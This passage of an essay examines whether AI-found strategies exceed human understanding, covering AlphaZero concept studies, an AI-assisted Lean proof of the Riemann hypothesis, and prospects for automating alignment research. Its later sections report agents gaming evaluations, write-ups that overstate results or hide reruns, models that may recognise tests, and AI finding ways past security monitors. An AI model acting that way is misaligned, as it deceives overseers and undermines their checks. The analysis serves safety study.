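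Nobody has yet tallied the sources of the ideas in the successful proofs. Specialists could start by tracing the main steps of 50 proofs drawn at random from the October release. They could then estimate, to within about 13 percentage points, the share of proofs in which every essential step has a recognisable human source. The estimate would be too low because they would miss sources they didn't know. But it wouldn't depend on people like Miller and Roman Sauer happening to recognise their own work.

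## Whether humans can understand what the machines found

Specialists can trace the ideas in a proof only if they can follow it. Roman Sauer recognised his own trick in two of OpenAI's proofs because he understood enough of the steps around it. Readers have not yet been able to follow some other AI results, and some mathematicians fear this will become normal. But a proof can baffle people for more ordinary reasons than a strategy beyond human understanding, which is one that experts can't grasp even after studying why it works.

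Chess offers better-controlled evidence than mathematics because researchers can examine the internal workings of the program that found a strategy, then test whether grandmasters can learn that strategy.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. If the way it represents chess had nothing in common with human concepts, people might be unable to explain its moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested for this overlap by looking for human chess concepts in its network.

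For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights so that the total matched a score for a human concept, such as king safety, across many positions. The scores came from formulas that programmers had written into other chess programs.

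The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one could compute king safety directly from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues therefore used only weighted sums and pushed most of the weights to zero.

They also tried to predict the same scores from the raw board. Material can be calculated as a weighted sum over the board, because a queen adds the same amount wherever it stands. But such a sum can't capture whether a rook attacks the king, which depends on whether the squares between them are empty. Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's inner layers than from the board, so the network had already partly computed them.

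AlphaZero trained without human games, so these concepts probably come from chess itself, like the joseki that AlphaGo Zero found in Go. The chess concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. AlphaZero evaluated positions mainly by material early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

A probe shows that a concept and the activations vary together, but not that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. The predictions were also imperfect, which may be due to crude formulas, the limits of a weighted sum, or knowledge that human players don't have.

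### Finding concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for knowledge of that last kind. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, which focused the search on what the program had learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's tree search picks one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice and corresponds to a direction in the activations. A direction is a list of weights, like a probe's. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 along the chosen line and 2, 3 and 1 along a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would separate the two lines by giving the chosen one a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 3.

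The layer they mostly used has 16,384 activations, and many different lists of weights would separate any two lines of play. They therefore compared the chosen line with several rejected ones and looked for weights that scored the chosen line higher at every move. Of the lists that did this, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most weights at zero. Unlike McGrath's probes, the method doesn't need anyone to name or score the concept beforehand.

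The researchers checked the method on strategic themes people already know. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations along a theme's direction, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows the direction can influence which move the network chooses.

Many of the directions were useless for teaching because they captured familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the finished program's moves in positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

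Their second filter was for novelty. They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the layer they used most, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human positions, although the boards were about equally varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately than the human ones did, however many directions were used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

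The novelty filter is fairly lenient. A concept can pass by fitting AlphaZero's games slightly better than human ones, even if some players have known it for years. The filter is also based only on how people played, and players may understand ideas they seldom get to use.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each player saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each, but got no description of the concepts in words. The players then studied AlphaZero's solutions and some of the lines it had calculated, before trying new puzzles on the same concepts.

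| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no control group, so the final puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have warmed up. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so players who had just seen a dozen of its solutions may have learned to guess its moves without understanding the reasons for them. The scores could also be too low, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

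The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the natural square. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king, so in one line White can play a queen sacrifice several moves later that would otherwise lose. When shown the solution, the grandmaster saw the point at once, called the bishop move clever and explained how the pawn would give White something to attack. The player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

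Another concept involved giving up material for space. Before the training, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. On a later puzzle about the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Players can therefore find the right move while only partly understanding the concept behind it.

Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The grandmasters were surprised mostly by where AlphaZero applied such ideas, often against rules of thumb that players learn early, such as bringing the king to safety quickly. Habit made these concepts hard for people to find, and a few examples were often enough to overcome it.

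The study shows that grandmasters can learn at least some concepts that AlphaZero uses and that are missing from their own games. It could not have found a concept beyond human understanding, because the researchers kept only concepts that looked easy to teach. The 97.6% they discarded may not be beyond human understanding either, since many were probably familiar or useless.

### Passing a machine's strategy on

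People may still lose a strategy they learned from a machine once the machine is gone. In the route-finding experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, the programs' strategy was to accept early losses for larger gains later. Of the 15 groups whose first generation included programs, nine kept this strategy to the end.

Each newcomer saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one player to learn from. The newcomer then watched that player's route through a network, copied it and tried the same network alone. Nobody knew which players were programs, but 90% of the first newcomers picked a program. Every network was different, so memorising a route did not help.

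Players also wrote down how they approached the task. In the groups that had started with programs, 30% to 50% of players in each later generation described accepting losses on purpose, while almost nobody in the other groups did. Later players never saw these notes, so the strategy spread by example, and many of the people who learned it could describe it.

Some of the benefit may have been lost as each generation passed the strategy on. Groups that had started with programs led the others by about 405 points in the first generation of newcomers and by about 229 in the last, but both estimates are too imprecise to confirm that the lead shrank.

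The strategy in this experiment can be explained in one sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated strategies that varied in how hard they were to find and to teach. Machines made a lasting difference only when people were unlikely to find the strategy themselves but could pass it on reasonably well. The researchers contrast this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is superhuman at the task but whose predictions have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. AlphaFold is therefore a better candidate for a strategy beyond human understanding than anything the grandmasters saw.

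### Whether people need new words

People in the route-finding experiment could explain in ordinary language what they had learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that such explanations will often fail because machines' concepts differ from ours. They want researchers to coin words for machine concepts and to teach machines words for human ones.

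One argument for coining new words is that familiar labels mislead. Researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they don't yet know what the unit responds to. Another argument is that words can be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

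Hewitt and colleagues tried this on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary. One word controlled the length of its answers, another made them more varied, and a third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. The first two teach the model about human concepts, so only the third, which conveys a machine concept to humans, is relevant here.

One objection is that a long description in existing words can replace any missing term. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. That concession weakens the claim in their title from "can't understand" to "can't understand conveniently". The grandmasters learned unnamed concepts from examples, which also counts against the stronger claim.

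The inconvenience of lacking names can be serious, though, when concepts build on each other, because descriptions of even simple ideas can become too long to read. Suppose the first concept takes ten words to describe, and describing each later one takes ten mentions of the concept before it. If every concept has a one-word name, each description is ten words long, but without names the second takes 100 words and the fifth takes 100,000.

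Hewitt and colleagues cite Move 37 as a machine concept that people have yet to understand. Go players can explain what the stone did in that game, but they find it harder to say in general when such a move is worth giving the opponent an extra row of territory. A new word for the concept would have to convey that general condition.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's announcement of 20 November 2026 consisted of a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

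In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the note. Its timeline begins with a result OpenAI released on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge writes that the proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have. Mathematicians construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. But if the polynomial has a tenfold zero at each solution, each solution counts as ten of the 100 zeros, so there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect such repeated zeros with derivatives. For example, x² has a double zero at 0 because x² and its derivative, 2x, are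 both zero there.

Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so this trick is hard to apply to them. Alpöge says that he set the overall direction, combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude went far ahead of him towards the end. Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X, or a million lifts if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

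On this account, the proof uses a human method and a human tool, but applies the tool at an extreme length. It resembles the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, where the decisive step was to let the degree of the number fields go to infinity. But the account comes from one participant, who says there were tens of such surprises and describes only one. The other steps may be more familiar than this one, or less.

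Other mathematicians could initially say little about the ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects their first reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

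#### Checking the code

Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
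- Several independent programs accepted every step. For two of these programs there is a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

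#### Making it shorter

Alpöge said in his note that he had not released a written paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he said the number was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, and he suspected most of it was unnecessary. He had let the Lean code grow partly because he found big numbers funny.

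On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, it comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition is about 220 times shorter than the original and about five times as long as the Lean proof of the unit distance result. It passed the same kinds of checks.

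Five days of work removed more than 99% of the lines. The code was originally that long mostly because of how Alpöge and Claude had produced it, so its length should not count as evidence that humans cannot understand the ideas.

Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the overall plan but still has to trust the computer for the core of the proof.

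In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), the mathematician Christina Pagel describes the remaining problem as one of extraction. She argues that the code almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Finding these links is a different problem from understanding them once they are found.

### Bad writing, length and alien ideas

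The papers that OpenAI released in October drew similar complaints. In reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton, who had taken only a cursory look, said that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. Nicholas Williams also thought mathematicians would need a good while to digest the papers, but neither he nor Wilton said that the ideas were impossible to follow.

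Bad writing is the easiest of these problems to fix, because someone who understands the argument can rewrite it. The nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance disproof published a simpler version of it. Simpler proofs also appeared within two days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Rewriting would not have helped so much if the ideas themselves had been the difficulty.

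Length is harder to deal with, but people were writing very long proofs before machines were. They wrote more than 10,000 journal pages to classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to almost prove that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824.

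Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to focus less on being first and more on finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Abel's six pages are a good example. A first proof often contains detours that its author needed at the time, but readers can learn the result without them.

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) treats understanding a proof as a kind of compression. Letovsky measures a proof's length after allowing it to use any definition or theorem in a shared library. A proof can also become shorter if its author defines a recurring pattern once. For example, a 200-line argument that appears 1,000 times takes up 200,000 lines, but stating it once and citing it 1,000 times takes about 1,200. Letovsky suggests that AI proofs may be hard to read partly because the systems fail to introduce such definitions.

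This fits the first rewriting of the Riemann proof, but a shorter proof is not always clearer. The proof's readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. People need some repetition, examples and reminders of what a step is for, all of which a compressor would remove.

Ideas too alien for humans to understand would be a more serious obstacle, because even a short, well-written proof could contain them. The October papers offer little evidence of such ideas so far. Specialists have worked through the proof of the first strip without zeros, and Ryan Williams understood the Exponential Time Hypothesis proof well enough to pick out the one piece that seemed new to him. In the cases experts have studied closely, they have found new ideas but none that they couldn't understand.

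That record is biased towards the results that attracted the most attention. Most of the 722 manuscripts have had far fewer readers, and people who give up on a paper rarely report it. A more informative test would be to give specialists a random sample of the October papers, rewritten as clearly as possible, and ask them a year later which steps they still could not explain.

### Checking without understanding

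De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that standard, Alpöge's code is not a proof.

This dispute is partly about what to call the code. The Riemann hypothesis is true either way, and mathematicians can now drop it as an assumption from a century of theorems. De Toffoli and Duede are right that checking a theorem doesn't explain it. But whether people can find insight in this code is an open question that couldn't be settled in its first two weeks. If mathematicians eventually learn to explain the argument, the same code would meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard.

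People may settle for explanations that don't match what the computer checked. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which mathematicians trust the statements in earlier work more easily than the ideas behind them, though he stresses that this is not a prediction. He notes that some formal versions already differ from the English text in ways that readers may miss. A language model asked to explain a Lean proof could likewise produce a fluent account of a different argument, or of no valid argument. Rubinstein guards against this by numbering every claim that his guide leaves unproved and listing what it takes from the Lean code.

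A strategy that experts can check but never grasp would have to remain obscure even after people and machines had rewritten it clearly, made it as short as they could, named its recurring parts, and studied it for years. Experts would still be unable to do what people who understand a strategy normally can. They could not reconstruct it from a few hints, which is Timothy Gowers's measure of a proof's difficulty. They also could not predict which step would fail if one of the conditions changed, or adapt the strategy to a related problem without going back to the machine.

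Perfect play in some chess endgames comes close to being a strategy humans can't understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces by calculating backwards from the end of the game. In some of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves against the best defence, and grandmasters can't say what most of the moves are for. A computer can check the tables, but there may be no explanation of a given move shorter than the calculation itself. Because the tables come from exhaustive calculation rather than a system that learned, they show that such strategies can exist, but not that AI systems often find them.

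The claim that humans will never understand a method is also a prediction, and a good explanation could overturn it at any time. For the Riemann proof, the most useful sign will be what mathematicians can do with the method. Alpöge expects it to extend to the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a wider class of functions. If number theorists can carry out that extension on paper and explain why each step is there, they will have understood the proof. If only machines can do it ten years from now, even though everyone has a short, clear version of the proof, there will be a much stronger case that the method is beyond human understanding.

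## What follows for the hope that AI will solve alignment research problems

Lean can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct before anyone understands it. Most questions in alignment research have no such checker, but OpenAI still gives alignment as one of its reasons for automating research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI writes that "automated research could help us solve alignment" and that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also says it can't assume safety work will keep pace with its models' abilities.

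The argument behind this hope goes roughly like this:

1. AI has solved problems that defeated experts for decades.
2. Alignment research has problems that have defeated experts.
3. So AI will be able to solve those problems too.

Being superhuman at one task implies nothing about another, so AI's success on mathematics problems that experts couldn't solve doesn't show that it will solve alignment problems. That conclusion could follow only if the same obstacle stops experts in both fields.

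Recombining human ideas is probably enough to solve some alignment problems. Mathematicians missed the disproof of the unit distance conjecture partly because they believed the conjecture, and missed the proof of Erdős problem 1196 partly because another route looked more attractive. Alignment researchers surely have fashions and false beliefs too, and a system that has read everything and doesn't get tired could help them find what they have missed as a result.

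But mathematicians knew what would count as an answer. A model that behaves well in every test may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may behave well because it has detected that they are testing it. Researchers don't agree on what evidence would show which is true, so part of the problem is to work out what a solution would look like.

### How new the solutions must be

A solution to an open alignment problem would normally be one that nobody has published. But the answer might already be in a paper from another field, just as GPT-5 found published answers to ten Erdős problems that people had listed as open.

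AI could also help by solving problems that people would eventually solve themselves, if it solves them soon enough. Suppose people would solve a problem in 2046 without AI but need the answer by 2030. An AI that solved it in 2028 would meet that need.

Even if AI only recombines human ideas, that may be enough for many alignment problems, and the history of the field supports this. Developers turned base models into usable assistants largely by rewarding them for answers that people prefer. This method combined two older ideas, reinforcement learning and a second model that predicts people's preferences. The linear probes that researchers use to look for signs of deception inside a model are based on some of the oldest tools in statistics. If people made progress by combining existing methods, AI could too.

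A solution beyond human understanding would be worse than one people can understand. Engineers who don't know why a safety method works can't predict when it will stop working, and they would have to rely on tests that a misaligned model might recognise as tests. For AI to solve alignment research problems, its solutions therefore need to be non-human only in the first of the four senses, and preferably not in the last.

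This makes the demand for originality fairly modest. Choosing the right combination is harder, because someone or something has to reject the wrong ones.

### Answers that only look right

Suppose an AI system gives one right answer in 10,000 attempts. A verifier like Lean would pick it out. Human reviewers who accept every right answer and catch 99% of wrong ones would accept about 100 wrong answers along with it, so an answer that passes review has about a 1% chance of being right.

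The same reviewers would do well on an easier problem where one attempt in ten was right, accepting 1,000 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Imperfect review therefore does the most damage on problems where right answers are rare, which are the ones experts have failed to solve.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research contains many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It warns that even if AI agents don't sabotage the work, mistakes could add up to a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, and a company could then unintentionally deploy a misaligned system.

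People already do alignment research without a verifier, but the paper argues that AI would make things worse, mainly because of how agents are trained. If developers reward agents for work that reviewers accept, training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors may also differ from the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to spot, and people may be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments at all.

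Using more AI reviewers may not help much, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of serious errors. About 1% of the errors get past both if their misses are unrelated, but nearly 10% could if the reviewers are copies of the same model.

These are arguments rather than measurements, so they don't show how large the effect would be. But the arithmetic about rare answers applies to any system that makes many attempts and has its answers checked by a fallible judge.

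Checking a proof can take a lot of work even when everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes receiving an AI proof that solved an open problem the researcher had first posted in 2015. Ryan O'Donnell had obtained it from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the first try, in nearly an hour. The proof ran to more than seven pages, and the researcher, who works in that area, could not keep all its notation in mind or see the intuition behind it. It seemed easier to prove the result again from scratch, and the new proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger.

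It helped to know the problem's answer in advance. But an alignment researcher who receives seven difficult pages arguing that a training method is safe usually can't replace them with a two-page proof.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Studies of AI-generated research ideas show how well experts judge proposals before anyone has tried them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 language processing researchers to write ideas for new projects. Other experts reviewed these and a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The model's ideas averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas about 4.8.

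However, only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out ideas assigned to them at random. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Experts reading the proposals had apparently missed weaknesses that became visible once someone carried out the ideas.

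In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that in 24% of the documents, the method closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from earlier work without acknowledging it. A reviewer who doesn't know the source will give such an idea a high score for novelty, which may explain part of the model's lead in the first study.

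Both weaknesses matter for alignment, where carrying out an idea may not reveal that it is wrong. Disappointing experimental results exposed many of the weak proposals about language processing. But a weak method for detecting deception might perform well in every experiment and fail only on a model that deceives in a way nobody has tested.

The models in these studies are now very old, so their scores say little about what AI can do at the end of 2026.

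### Current models on open-ended projects

In a test called InnovationEval, Epoch AI gave newer models a whole research project: inventing a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, without internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the SDPO paper.

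On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and allowing for the extra time cut the figure to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which makes a useless method look better through luck. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

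Later models had probably read the SDPO paper during training and still didn't match its result, so a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the models' failure. They also had trouble carrying out the work. SDPO is a demanding comparison because Owen and Bye chose a published success, and many human projects with the same budget would presumably produce nothing comparable. The test shows only what these models could not yet do in one project, which is far from showing a limit on what AI can do in research.

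Epoch also tests models on work its own staff do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

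In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even newer models did not meet Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have AI review AI research.

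Unlike systems that rely on their first attempts, OpenAI's model went through a wide range of ideas before disproving the unit distance conjecture. A plausible explanation is that a bad proof attempt eventually gets stuck, whereas an AI can carry a mediocre research plan through to a finished report. If so, the lack of a verifier affects the search for ideas as well as the final check.

But having a verifier isn't always enough. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from AI development, such as choosing training data or designing a model, contributed by about 60 AI researchers. Each task comes with a working solution, and a hidden test measures how much of the gap between that solution's score and a perfect score an agent closes. For example, an agent that raises accuracy from 11% to 74% has closed 63 of the 89 missing points, or 71%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra,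 closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about initial training.

These scores don't show how the models compare with people, because a perfect score may be impossible for anyone. But they suggest that a clear way to score results isn't enough to make research easy for AI. In many such tasks, an agent has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, so it can't test millions of ideas as easily as it can check lines of Lean.

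#### What OpenAI hands over to agents

OpenAI's account of its own research is more favourable. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

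These percentages describe tasks a researcher has already chosen. OpenAI said in its September instalment that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

People's advantage over AI in research ideas may be shrinking. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights about initial training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

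The same article reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The study was not a controlled experiment, and progress on such tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. AI is already speeding up parts of AI research, but the evidence is weakest for deciding what to ask and recognising a good answer, which are the parts alignment most needs.

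### Agents that repaired alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports a direct test of AI agents on alignment research. Each agent was built with Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce one known fault in a model through further training. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

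The best methods the agents proposed outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

This supports the hope, because the task was alignment research and the agents came up with the winning methods. However, the comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents could learn from their results and try again, and the comparison uses the best of what they found. People with the same feedback might have closed some of the gap.

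It's also unclear why the human ideas didn't help. The agents' own ideas may have been just as good, feedback from the score may have mattered so much that the starting point made little difference, or the agents may have been poor at developing other people's ideas.

Some agents tried to cheat. They resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, much as Fable 5 had rerun its experiments, or they built training data that imitated the benchmark used to score them. Training on such data can raise a model's score without making it more honest outside the test.

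The experiment worked because researchers had already described each fault well enough to measure it. Such experiments are useful for the many faults that developers know about, but the harder problems include faults that nobody has described and faults that a model hides when someone tests for them.

### Making alignment questions checkable

The experiment also supports a second reply to sceptics, that researchers can restate parts of alignment so that a computer can check the answers. This fits the conclusion of Dharna and colleagues, who expect AI's unexpected solutions to speed up science when people give it well-scoped objectives and verify the results rigorously.

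One way to do this is for researchers to train a model to pursue a secret aim and then ask agents to discover it. Because the researchers would know the right answer, they could score thousands of attempts, and a method that found many different secret aims would deserve some trust. It might still miss an aim that arose by accident, since the model could store such an aim differently from one trained in on purpose.

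Restating a question can also change it. Suppose a test for sycophancy consists of 200 questions in which the user states a false opinion, and the model scores a point each time it disagrees. A model that contradicts everybody would get full marks. Researchers can revise the test, but each revision addresses a failure that somebody has thought of. Adding 200 questions in which the user is right would catch the model that always disagrees, but not one that flatters users only about their poetry.

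Mathematics has the same difficulty in a milder form. Most of Aletheia's correct answers to Erdős problems addressed a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Mathematicians could tell because they knew what he meant. When the question is whether a model is trustworthy, people may disagree about what they meant even after seeing the answer.

However, a restatement can be useful without capturing the whole question. Claims that a safety method fails are often much easier to check than claims that it works. Suppose a company uses a monitor to stop an AI agent from copying secret files. If another AI finds a way past the monitor, researchers can run the attack and see whether the agent copies the files. If it does, that refutes the claim that the monitor is secure, just as one counterexample refutes a conjecture. The researchers don't need to trust the AI that found the attack or understand how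 it had the idea.

An argument that the monitor is secure would need to cover every attack, including those nobody has tried. For a small piece of software, it may be possible to prove this in Lean. For a large neural network acting in the world, it isn't yet possible to write down the statement to prove. If agents search for a month without getting past the monitor, that is some evidence that it is secure, but how much depends on how good the agents are at finding attacks and whether they were really trying.

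AI will therefore probably help researchers find flaws in proposed alignment methods before it helps them show that one is safe. Researchers can improve some of these methods by fixing each flaw and having the agents attack again. But this process won't reveal attacks that the agents can't find or choose not to report.

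## What follows for the fear of unanticipated exploits

An AI agent that gets past a monitor during a test helps its developers by exposing a weakness. Many people fear that outside a test, a capable system pursuing an unintended goal or working for a criminal will find such an exploit before anyone has thought to block it.

A common reassurance is that AI systems learned what they know from people, so people can work out what they will try. It has four premises:

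1. AI systems only recombine what humans know.
2. Their exploits therefore consist of parts that humans know.
3. People can foresee what someone could do with parts they know.
4. Defenders will block whatever people can foresee.

The first premise is false for AI in general. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, used stray physical effects in a way with no known human source. The premise is closer to the truth for language models, since experts have traced most parts of the AI proofs they have studied to earlier work.

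The third premise fails even if the first two hold. There are about 167 billion ways to choose three techniques from 10,000, far more than one person could check. The parts of the unit distance disproof had been in print for years, yet the disproof still surprised the field.

The fourth premise treats humanity as a single defender. But even if ten specialists know a trick, an engineer who has never heard of it can't plan for it. The engineer also has to block every route, because an attacker needs only one.

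"Foresee" is ambiguous too, since it can mean expecting a kind of exploit or identifying a particular one. A programmer can be sure that a million lines of new code contain security holes without being able to point to one. People often foresee exploits only in the first sense, but they would need to identify the particular hole to fix it.

### Specification gaming

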